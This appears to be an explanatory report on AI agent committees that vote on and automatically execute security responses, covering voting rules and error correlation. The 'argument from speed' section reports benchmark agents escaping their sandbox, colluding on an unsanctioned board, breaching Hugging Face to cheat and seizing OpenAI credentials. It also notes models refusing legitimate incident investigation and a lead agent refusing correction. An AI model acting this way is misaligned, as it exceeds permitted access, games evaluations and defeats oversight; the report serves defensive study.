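# Automated threat responses chosen by committees of AI agents: accuracy, correction, appeal, accountability and legitimacy

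## What is an automated response chosen by AI agents, and do such systems exist?

In an automated response chosen by AI agents, several agents vote on how to act against a detected threat, and software carries out the chosen action without a person approving it first. The agents that vote are called a committee. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), that reads information, decides what to do next and does it by issuing commands to other software. The threat may be an intruder in a computer network, a fraudulent account or another agent that has acted outside its instructions. The response may cut off a machine, a user or an agent.

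For decades, antivirus programs and spam filters have acted without human approval, but mostly by fixed rules and on small things, such as one file or one message. People have tended to make larger decisions, such as taking a company server offline. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes current practice as relying heavily on human operators to interpret fragmented evidence and turn their decisions into specific operations. A fully automated committee would take over both tasks.

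### From alert to response

Suppose that monitoring software at a company notices thousands of files on one server changing their names within a few minutes. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key, does this. So does an approved migration, in which the IT department moves files to a new system. Seven agents examine the alert and choose among four responses, each more disruptive than the one above it:

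- monitor the server, which counts as not acting
- end the session of the account that is renaming the files
- isolate the server from the network
- shut down the network segment, which takes every machine on it offline

The case passes through five stages: detection, proposal, voting, execution and review. Software raises the alert. The agents read logs and other records and propose responses. They then vote, and a voting rule turns their seven votes into one result. Software issues the commands that end the session or isolate the server. Afterwards, a person or an automated system checks whether the response was right and tries to undo it if it was wrong.

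How much a person does at each stage depends on the design. In an advisory system, the agents only recommend a response. In a supervised system, software can carry out the response, but only after a person approves it. A fully automated system carries out the response without waiting for approval.

| Stage | Person's part in an advisory system | Person's part in a supervised system | Person's part in a fully automated system |
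|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reads the alerts | Reads the alerts, or waits for a request to approve something | None, beyond setting up the monitoring |
| Proposal | Weighs the agents' suggestions against other options | Can amend the suggestions | None, beyond writing the list of permitted responses beforehand |
| Vote | Treats the result as advice and decides | Approves or rejects the winning response | None |
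| Execution | Carries out the response | Watches software carry it out | None, though a stop switch may exist |
| Review | Checks the outcome | Checks the outcome, including the approval | Sees the case for the first time, if at all |

Some designs give a person a few minutes to object and carry out the response if nobody does. Such a design is fully automated, even if the notification names a person, because the response can run without anyone doing anything.

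### What can go wrong

The committee can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a response to something harmless, as when the agents isolate the server during the migration and staff lose access to their files. A miss is a failure to respond to a real threat, as when the agents leave the ransomware to go on encrypting.

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how often each would happen. One alert in ten is a real attack, and each agent votes to act in 80% of attacks and 10% of harmless cases. Out of 1,000 alerts, an agent working alone would act on 80 of the 100 attacks and miss 20. It would also act on 90 of the 900 harmless cases. More than half of its 170 responses would therefore be false alarms, even though it would judge 89% of all alerts correctly, because harmless cases are nine times as common as attacks.

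Seven votes might improve on this, depending on the voting rule and on error correlation, the tendency of agents to be wrong on the same cases. If all seven agents run on the same model and read the same misleading log, they may all mistake the migration for ransomware, and a unanimous vote will then carry little more information than a single agent's opinion.

Other difficulties would remain even if the committee were usually right. Someone whose session it ends needs a way to appeal, which means asking a reviewer who can reverse the decision to look at it again. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain the decision and bear its consequences. It is harder to say who has that duty when seven programs each cast one vote. Legitimacy concerns whether the committee has the right to decide at all, and why the people whose access it cuts off should have to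 accept its decisions as binding.

### The argument from speed

The case for removing the person is that an attack can finish while someone is still reading the alert. A well-documented recent example is the intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

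According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents went from running code in a single worker pod (a small unit of a computing cluster) to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour.

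On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud service. They gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59, and one of them created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Software with the authority to suspend the runs at 12:03 could have prevented all of this if it had interpreted the alert correctly.

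That proviso matters, because approval was not the only thing missing. On 27 June a tool had already alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. People saw the alert and, at least with hindsight, misjudged it. The activity came from an authorised test, much as the renamed files in the example might come from an authorised migration, and a committee could well have voted the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several such signs before the breach. If *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, is accurate, several of Hugging Face's security tools also produced signals, but their priority did not rise as it should have and nothing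 connected them in time.

Thirteen hours is also long enough for a person who is awake and knows about the attack to step in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Both changes are meant to alert a person sooner, so the incident is stronger evidence for quick detection than for removing human approval. The case for removing approval is better when harm grows by the minute, as it would if ransomware were already encrypting files on the server.

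There is less doubt that AI can speed up the investigation that comes before a decision. Hugging Face found the intrusion through AI-assisted detection, and its analysis agents worked through the attack log in hours, when the company would have expected it to take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. Seven agents built on a model with such safeguards might all refuse to respond to the same genuine attack.

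OpenAI's new rules sit between supervision and full automation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A person still gives that order, but the company is also building infrastructure that would end a test run automatically if nobody answers the page. Its coding product, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines risky commands before they run and either blocks them or asks the user. Auto-review uses a single reviewing model, so there is no vote. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident.

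### Existing systems

Research prototypes contain most of the parts of a voting committee, though not together. *MALCDF* (Bhardwaj, Godika and Loonker, 2025) divides network defence among four agents that run on the same language model. One classifies an event, another adds what is known about similar attacks, a third proposes a response and the last writes a report for analysts. A coordinator "prefers consensus" to avoid duplicated work and conflicting actions. But the paper sets out no voting rule, and the agents do different jobs instead of each answering the same question. MALCDF belongs among the advisory systems because its response agent only suggests what to do, and the reported results cover only detection and speed.

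Its results come from 50 network records, 17 of them attacks and 33 harmless. The four agents caught 15 attacks, missed two and raised three false alarms, an accuracy of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. They took an average of 6.8 seconds per record. A single model doing the whole job got 39 records right, compared with 45 for the four agents, and took 5.7 seconds per record. This six-record difference is weak evidence that several agents do better than one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 79% to 96% for the four agents and 65% to 87% for the single model, and the four agents raised only one fewer false alarm. The table's figures for a conventional machine-learning detector also add up to 51 records instead of 50, probably because it lists six false alarms although the stated precision implies five.

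*LiaisonAgent* (Tang, Qing and Chen, 2026) comes closer to full automation. When software flags an employee's behaviour, such as a mass download of sensitive files, one agent questions the employee and, if the answers look suspicious, the employee's supervisor. A second agent weighs the answers against the technical evidence and reaches a verdict. A third acts on the verdict, for example by ending a session, blocking an address or isolating part of the network. The three work in sequence and only the second judges the case, so there is no vote here either. The system asks a security administrator for permission before it investigates. If it verifies a threat, it alerts human responders and starts containment, and the paper describes no separate approval for containment.

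The test used 2,000 alerts, which Tang and colleagues expanded into 16,000 cases by having another language model play the employee and the supervisor in different moods. The simulated employees sometimes lied, but the supervisors never did. They report that 95% of the risk judgements were correct and that an investigation took 48 seconds on average. That average excludes time spent waiting for people to answer, which the system allows to take hours or days. This complicates the argument from speed, because the quickest way to tell a migration from ransomware may be to ask the IT department, and the decision then depends on a person's reply.

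Other recent designs use safeguards other than voting. In *CyberLLM* (2026), a system for vehicles, one agent decides on the response, another writes the plan, and a guard checks the plan step by step. If the guard rejects a step, planning starts again. In *PocketAgents* (2026), agents submit structured reports, and a file for each agent limits which actions its reports may request. *BlueSTAR* (2026) instead lets fixed detectors act on a single event. For instance, an outgoing connection to a known attacker's address ends the session at once, and a language-model agent then considers what to add.

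*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents reach agreement and then act on it. A team of language-model defenders protected an area from a team of intruders, and when two defenders wanted the same task, the team held an auction to decide who got it. As long as nobody falsified reports, intruders broke through in 15% of episodes against this team, compared with 32% against defenders under a central commander and 29% against defenders acting independently. The defenders used the auction to assign tasks, not to decide whether a response was justified, which is the question the seven agents face with their server.

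A search of research preprints in October 2026 found no deployed system in which several agents vote on a security response and then carry it out. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company could run such a committee inside a product without publishing how it works. For now, these committees have to be studied through their separate parts, using panels of models that only vote and security tools and online platforms that act without voting.

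## How does a committee turn an alert into an action?

Before a committee can act on an alert, a person or program has to draft the options, give the agents evidence, count their votes and issue a command. Each of these steps can change the response even if no agent changes its opinion. No published system does all of this with a vote, so this section returns to the example of the seven agents and their server, adding details from systems that handle some of the steps.

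### Preparing the case

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a design that has no vote and makes the steps from alert to command unusually explicit. In one case, an attacker logs in with a finance employee's stolen password. Software puts the alert into a standard format and adds context, such as that the employee has never used the database being contacted. A language model then proposes three explanations: stolen credentials, abuse of login tickets, or a harmless misconfiguration. Software compares these with a map of the network and its permissions, and rejects the harmless explanation because no service or scheduled task is linked to the account.

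A formula then scores three responses as 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact. Isolating the employee's workstation scores 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and monitoring 0.105. The system can execute low-impact responses immediately, while an analyst reviews high-impact ones. The process took about half a second on a simulated network of 50 machines, in a dry run that changed nothing.

The weights in the formula hardly affect the choice here. Isolation has better estimated containment and a lower estimated business impact than disabling the account, so it scores higher under any positive weights. Monitoring would win only if business impact counted more than five times as much as containment. The outcome depended more on two earlier steps, making the estimates and rejecting the harmless explanation. If the IT department had forgotten to register its migration, a similar check could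 have removed "migration" from the server's case before any agent voted.

A committee would replace the formula with votes, but its agents would need similar evidence. *PocketAgents* gives each agent a limited number of queries and a file describing what is normal, such as trusted parts of the network and expected services. In one trial, a web server was exchanging data with a single address through two ports (numbered channels for different services), one carrying ordinary monitoring traffic and the other the attacker's. The agent blocked only the attacker's port. A committee voting on whether to block the whole address would have had to choose between losing the monitoring and leaving the attacker connected.

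Agents that read the same file share its errors, but if the seven agents read different records, the one that sees the migration on the IT department's calendar may be outvoted by the six that don't. Written reasons can help. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent choosing how to contain ransomware should cite log records, weigh data security against disruption, and predict what will happen if nobody acts.

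The agents can vote before or after discussing the case. Voting first keeps their judgements independent. Discussion lets the agent that read the calendar tell the others what it found, but it also lets a confident mistake spread. A committee could vote, discuss and vote again, keeping both sets of votes for review.

Agents can also work in sequence. In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025), one agent diagnoses the incident, another plans a remedy from that diagnosis, and a third assesses the plan's risks. A wrong diagnosis can carry into the plan and the risk assessment, so agreement among the agents would not amount to three independent opinions.

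### Counting the votes

Suppose three of the seven agents vote to shut down the network segment, two to isolate the server and two to end the session. Under plurality voting, the response with the most votes wins, so software shuts down the segment even though four agents voted for something milder. This is called vote splitting, because those four agents divided their votes between two similar responses.

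The median rule orders the seven votes from mildest to most severe and selects the fourth, which is for isolating the server. Isolation also beats each alternative head to head. It beats shutting down the segment by 4–3, because the two agents that voted to end the session ranked isolation above a shutdown, and it beats ending the session by 5–2.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the server | What it is good for |
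|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (k-of-n) | Acts when at least k agents vote for an action | No action if k is 4, because no response has four votes | A yes-or-no decision on one action |
| Plurality | Picks the response with the most first choices | Shut down the segment | Two options, or several that are clearly different |
| Ranking, by Borda count | Gives points for each place in an agent's ranking | Isolate the server | Finding a response that most agents find acceptable |
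| Scoring | Adds up the numbers agents give each response | Depends on the scores | Taking account of how strongly agents favour a response |
| Weighted votes | Counts some agents' votes more than others' | Depends on the weights | Agents with better evidence or better records |
| Veto | Lets a chosen agent block a response | Depends on what follows a block | Preventing rare but very damaging responses |
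| Median | Takes the middle vote on a scale of severity | Isolate the server | Responses that run from mild to severe |

Under a Borda count with two points for first place and one for second, isolation gets nine points and the other two responses get six each. These scores assume that the two agents who favour isolation would rather end the session than shut down the segment.

Another ranking rule, instant-runoff voting, repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Here, isolation and ending the session tie for last place with two votes each. Whichever is removed, its votes go to the other, which then beats a shutdown by 4–3, so the outcome depends on the tie-break. An approval ballot avoids some of this by letting each agent mark every response it finds acceptable. *LLM Voting* (2024) gave language models such ballots, with the same instructions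 as human voters, in an experiment on choosing public projects.

Scores carry more information than rankings, but they can let a minority with strong opinions win. Suppose four agents give isolation 6 out of 10 and a shutdown 5, while the other three give a shutdown 10 and isolation 4. The shutdown wins by 50 points to 36, although four of the seven prefer isolation. This result may be right if the three have seen the ransomware spreading, and wrong if they tend to give extreme scores. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a related method, in which each agent assigns a probability to every answer and the system takes a weighted average.

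If a committee weights its votes, someone has to decide which agents should get more. Suppose one of the agents that want to end the session gets three votes because only it can read the IT department's calendar. Under plurality voting, the committee then ends the session, with four votes against three for a shutdown and two for isolation. The median of the nine votes is still isolation. A veto gives one agent even more power, but only to block responses. An agent that knows which servers a hospital depends on might reasonably have a veto, although a fault in that agent could then block every response.

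It is less clear how much the choice of voting rule matters in practice. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most let one agent decide or used plurality voting. They had ten copies of the same model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions and compared six voting rules based on those rankings. On one standard test, a GPT-4 agent chosen at random was right 75.6% of the time, while the six rules scored between 81.9% and 82.5%. Across all eight models and three tests, the largest gap between two of the six rules was 2.3 percentage points.

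Copies of one model probably share many first choices, in which case most rules pick the same winner. The questions also had one correct answer each, whereas a committee may face several defensible responses. Results varied more with scoring. When the copies gave scores, Mistral-7B, a small model, fell from 71.0% to 53.1% on one test, while GPT-4 rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues also found that plurality was worse than Borda at ruling out the worst answers, which could matter more to a security committee than finding the best response.

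### Majorities that go in circles

The server's four responses run from mild to severe, but responses do not always form a scale. Suppose the agents disagree about what kind of attack they are looking at, and the options are to isolate the server, disable the account or block outgoing traffic. The seven agents rank them as follows:

- Three suspect malware on the server: isolate, disable, block.
- Two suspect a stolen password: disable, block, isolate.
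- Two suspect that someone is copying data out: block, isolate, disable.

Isolating beats disabling 5–2, disabling beats blocking 5–2, and blocking beats isolating 4–3. Whichever response the committee picks, a majority prefers another. This is a cyclical majority, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

If the committee compares two responses and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result, because the response left out of the first vote wins. For example, if the first vote is between isolating and disabling, the committee ends up blocking. A program that sets the order could therefore produce any of the three results without changing a vote.

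The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty extends well beyond pairwise votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles while also meeting three other conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one voter from always deciding the outcome, and compare any two options using only the voters' preferences between those two.

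This result rules out a perfect method of combining the agents' rankings, but it does not mean that every vote will produce a circular ranking or that all rules are equally bad. It applies only when there are more than two possible responses. It also does not cover scores, although one agent's 8 may not mean the same as another's.

The theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but a scale of severity can exclude the combinations that cause cycles. Suppose every agent has a favourite point on the same scale and likes responses less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces the study of how restrictions like this prevent cycles back to Duncan Black's work in 1948. With an odd number of agents, the median favourite then beats every alternative head to head, as isolation did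 with the server. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's cycle is not single-peaked on any ordering of the options. The malware example has the same pattern of rankings, so no scale of severity could prevent its cycle.

No one seems to have measured how often security agents would produce cycles. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found cycles in 1,249 of 3,600 sets of comparisons made by language models, or 34.7%. But in each set, one model judged seven similar AI systems on five questions, which in effect acted as the voters. Seven close competitors also allow many more possible cycles than three or four distinct responses, so the rate would probably be lower for a committee like the one in the example.

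Even a single agent's preferences may be inconsistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that language models comparing options in pairs often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Asking each agent for one complete ranking prevents such cycles in its answer, but may only hide the inconsistency.

A committee can decide in advance how to resolve a cycle. Under the ranked-pairs rule, it accepts the largest majorities first and ignores any that would contradict them. In the malware example, it would keep the two 5–2 results and ignore the 4–3 one, so isolation would win.

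### Who controls the options

If the program that drafted the server's options had left out ending the session, the two agents who favoured it would have voted for isolation. The committee would then have isolated the server by a 4–3 plurality vote instead of shutting down the segment. Adding options can also change the result. If the list had offered both an immediate shutdown and a shutdown in five minutes, the three agents who favoured a shutdown might have split their votes.

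Whoever drafts the list can also leave out the best response, and then the committee cannot choose it under any voting rule. Current agents do not reliably find complete remedies. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 leading models on ten compromised machines, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any of them. The models were better at handling problems that alerts had already exposed than at finding hidden intrusions. A list based on the alert alone could therefore omit the most important response.

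*Voting-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives one agent much of the control over the committee's answer. That agent drafts an answer, runs a vote in which other agents choose among suggested improvements, receives the result and can refine its answer before sending it. Votes can be equal or weighted by role, and the system records them so that people can later see which agent chose what. CSIRO warns that an agent with most of the decision rights could compromise the process, and that voting adds communication overhead.

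In the server example, the coordinating agent might propose shutting down the segment and ask the others whether to do it immediately, after a warning or in stages. The others could improve the proposal but not reject it. Letting them reject it would not fully solve the problem if the committee considered only one proposal at a time. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, gives the example of seven agents whose answers differ in quality. If the agent with the fourth-best answer becomes leader, it and the three agents with worse answers can approve its proposal by a majority, so the committee never votes on the three better answers.

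Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, separates drafting from judging. Several worker agents answer the same question in parallel without communicating, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria:

- whether it contradicts known facts
- whether it invents facts
- whether it follows the instructions
- whether it fits the context
- whether its logic holds

The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest combined score. It combines them using the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. Extreme scores affect it less than they affect an average. In one run, a hostile evaluator gave the best answer zero, but the answer's combined score was still 88.2 out of 100, compared with about 79 for a plain average.

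DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo compares this with 64 for a system that requires two-thirds of the votes to approve a leader's answer and 50 for one that requires a majority. The 64 and 50 come from an assumption about where the leader's answer would rank among the workers' answers, not from running the systems, so they are weak evidence about real votes. In the run with the hostile evaluator, DecentLLMs also scored a wrong answer (83.0) above a correct one (80.4).

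A security committee could use the same structure with different criteria, such as how well each response contains the attack, how much disruption it causes and how easy it is to reverse. Parallel drafting would make it harder for one agent to control the list, although workers built on the same model might all overlook the same option. *Can LLMs Rank?* also cites evidence that the order of options affects models' judgements. Showing each agent the options in a different random order would keep one response from always benefiting from its position.

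### Whether to act, and which action

A voting threshold can also block any response when all the agents want to act. Suppose the rule requires four votes for one response. In the server example, three of the seven agents vote for a shutdown, two for isolation and two for ending the session, so the software does nothing.

Plurality voting can fail in a similar way. If three agents think the renamed files come from a migration and vote only to monitor, while two vote for isolation and two vote to end the session, monitoring wins even though four of the seven think the server is under attack.

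Separate votes avoid both outcomes. The committee first decides whether to act, using a threshold that reflects the harm done by false alarms and misses. If the threshold is met, the committee chooses the response by the median or another suitable rule. The designers must also decide whether agents who opposed acting take part in the second vote. In the migration example, excluding them leaves a 2–2 tie between isolation and ending the session. Including them probably produces a 5–2 vote for ending the session, because agents who think the activity is harmless will prefer the milder response.

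A single vote can also combine the two decisions if each agent's choice counts as support for that response and every milder one. In the original example, all seven agents want at least to end the session, five want at least to isolate the server and three want to shut down the segment. Software can then carry out the most severe response that enough agents support. If the threshold is four agents, it isolates the server, which is the same result as the median. If the threshold is six, it ends the session. This method works only if agents that vote for a severe response also support the milder ones.

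Software must also distinguish a vote against acting from a failed vote. Agents in *PocketAgents* submit a form with a separate yes-or-no field for whether they confirm an attack. Of 18 simulated attacks, 13 led to a block, one ended with a valid form in which the agent did not confirm an attack, and four ended without a valid final form. In one of those four, the agent had written eight intermediate reports but left the report out of its final answer. If a committee counted missing forms as votes to do nothing, formatting errors could prevent a response that every agent supported.

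### Deadlines and commands

A committee needs a deadline short enough for the attack it faces, and a default action in case it reaches no decision. Reported times vary widely and are for different tasks. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), the median response took about six seconds, including nearly four to write an explanation. Blocks in *PocketAgents* came 26 to 76 seconds after the first instruction to the model. DecentLLMs took around 221 seconds to agree on an answer, which could be too slow for a server whose files are already being encrypted.

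The committee can sometimes act before every vote is in. Under the median rule, once four of the seven agents have voted for isolation or something more severe, the other three cannot make the result milder than isolation. Software can isolate the server immediately and wait for the remaining votes before deciding on a shutdown. It can also leave the written explanation until after the response, provided it has already recorded the votes and evidence.

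Which component can execute the committee's decision matters as much as the vote count. In one simulated incident in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent responded to a compromised network gateway by containing the wrong one. An analyst agent identified the right gateway and objected, but it could not change the command itself, and the lead refused to change the target. Even the analyst's final record listed the wrong machine as contained.

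A committee can reduce this risk by voting on the exact target as well as the type of response, and by having a simple program, rather than one of the voters, carry out the response. The program in *PocketAgents* enforces the list of permitted actions and checks that an agent's form is complete. *PocketAgents* also proposes checking that the target appears in the evidence the agent saw, but has so far done this only after the trials. That check would not have caught the gateway mistake, because the wrong gateway also appeared in the logs. To catch it, the program would need to compare the command with the target the agents had voted for.

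*SENTINEL-RL* adds a critic agent, which must validate even reversible containment measures before software carries them out. The critic can therefore veto a measure after the committee has chosen it, but it may make the same mistakes as the voting agents if it is built on the same model.

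## When does voting make the decision more accurate?

Voting makes a committee more accurate than its typical member when each agent is usually right and the agents make their mistakes on different cases. Current language models often meet the first condition, but they tend to misjudge the same cases. This limits how much voting can improve accuracy, however many agents take part.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

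The Marquis de Condorcet, who described cyclical majorities, also proved what is now known as the jury theorem. It concerns a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Suppose there are n voters, where n is odd, and each has the same probability p of answering correctly. Suppose also that they vote independently, so that one voter's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then:

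P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), adding the terms from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly j of the n voters are right. As voters join, P(n) rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

In the server example, the theorem needs two calculations, one for attacks and one for harmless cases, because the agents are better at recognising harmless cases. Each agent votes to act in 80% of attacks. The probability that at least four of seven do so is 0.115 + 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210, or about 96.7%. Each agent also votes to act in 10% of harmless cases, and the probability that at least four do so is only about 0.27%.

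Out of 1,000 alerts, 100 of them attacks, an independent committee would therefore act on about 97 attacks and two or three harmless cases. About 97.5% of its responses would be justified, meaning that there was a real attack, compared with 47% (80 out of 170) for one agent acting alone.

These averages can hide a group of cases on which p is below one half. Suppose each agent is right only 40% of the time about migrations that the IT department forgot to register. Even with independent votes, a majority of seven agents would be right about 29% of the time. The committee would therefore be less accurate than a single agent on these cases, and adding more agents would lower its accuracy further.

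### When agents share their mistakes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a simple model of this problem. Their committees approve or reject proposals, but the same mathematics applies to acting on an alert. In the model, each agent has a score for each case:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is a random number that all the agents share, and represents how misleading the case is to everyone. ε is a separate random number for each agent. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero. The error correlation, ρ, sets how much W matters. At ρ = 0 the agents err independently, and as ρ approaches 1 they all vote alike.

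An agent votes correctly if its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. This cut-off makes each agent right with probability p overall, whatever the correlation.

The limit for a very large committee follows in three steps:

- Fix W at some value w. The only remaining differences between agents are their separate random numbers, so their votes are independent again. Each is right with probability Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × w) / √(1 − ρ)).
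- Apply the jury theorem to that case. As the committee grows, its majority becomes certain to be right if this probability is above one half, and certain to be wrong if it is below.
- Find how often it is below. That happens when w is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, which has probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

The last expression is the error rate that remains with infinitely many agents. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) independently derived the same expression in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. Li and Hai prove that when votes are correlated in both attacks and harmless cases, some error remains under any rule that uses only the votes.

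In the server example, the limit is about 13.9% misses and 4.9% false alarms when ρ = 0.6, which is close to what Li and Hai measured between different models. The table applies these rates to 1,000 alerts and adds the figures for a committee of seven, calculated from the same model.

| Committee deciding by majority | Attacks missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 harmless cases | Responses that are justified |
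|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| Seven independent agents | 3 | 2 | 97.5% |
| Seven agents, ρ = 0.6 | 15 | 55 | 61% |
| Unlimited agents, ρ = 0.6 | 14 | 44 | 66% |

Voting still helps when the agents' errors are correlated, since the committee of seven makes 70 mistakes where one agent makes 110. But seven agents already achieve most of the possible improvement. The share of justified responses would not rise above about 66% however many agents were added, so about one response in three would still cut off a harmless user or machine.

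### How correlated are real models?

Li and Hai gave 28 language models 1,557 items with known answers. The items covered four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding planted errors in solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each item, which produced 174,384 votes.

The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on those that did not. It varied widely between pairs, with 90% of the estimates between roughly 0.24 and 0.85. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of an unlimited number of agents would still have 21% of a single agent's error rate at the low end of that range, and 90% at the high end. These estimates exclude models that approved or rejected almost everything,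 because their correlation cannot be measured reliably.

In Li and Hai's experiment, repeated votes by the same model were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes barely reduced the loss. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which voting among ten copies of GPT-4 raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The results possibly differ because Li and Hai's models had to answer in a single word, which left less room for their reasoning to vary. A committee of seven copies of a model that each give a quick verdict may therefore be little better than one copy.

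Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem in a different way. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry the same information as the panel's correlated ones, using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

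effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges would give 1.95, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6.

Kohli's 0.39 and Li and Hai's 0.6 are on different scales. Kohli's figure is the correlation between the judges' actual mistakes, while Li and Hai's is a value of ρ, which describes the hidden scores behind the votes. In the server example, ρ = 0.6 produces a correlation between votes of about 0.37 for attacks and 0.32 for harmless cases. By Kish's formula, the seven agents would then have between 2.2 and 2.4 effective votes, so the two results are roughly consistent.

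Agreement among Kohli's judges was still informative, though far less than if they had been independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the items where at least one disagreed. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer, but these judges did so on 29 items. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same wrong answer.

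Ambiguous questions may explain some of these mistakes, because the human annotators often disagreed too, but ambiguity does not explain the whole result. The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It had 1.99 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, which used fixed correct answers.

### Is the committee better than its best member?

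Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the first test, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The best judge clearly beat the panel on two related tests, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, and also beat it on the test of choosing the better response, by 95.5% to 92.7%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

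Voting was still more accurate than a typical member. The 15 models averaged about 75%, almost ten percentage points below the majority vote, and only four of them beat the majority. Kohli's nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first test, compared with the panel's 72.0%. An organisation that does not know which of its agents is best may therefore still gain from a vote. If it has enough past cases to identify the best agent, using that agent alone could be more accurate and cheaper, but a single fault or compromise could then determine every response.

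Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer even when the majority gets it wrong. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. To benefit from a correct minority, a committee needs to be able to tell when the minority is right.

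None of these tasks involved live threat response, and in all of them the models read the same text and could not gather more evidence. Security agents that consult different records might share fewer mistakes. But an intruder can shape the logs that all of them read, which could make their errors more alike. To measure how often its agents make the same mistakes, an organisation would need each agent's votes on past alerts and a reliable record of which alerts were real attacks. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 items, so a few hundred alerts might be enough for a first estimate, provided they included enough attacks.

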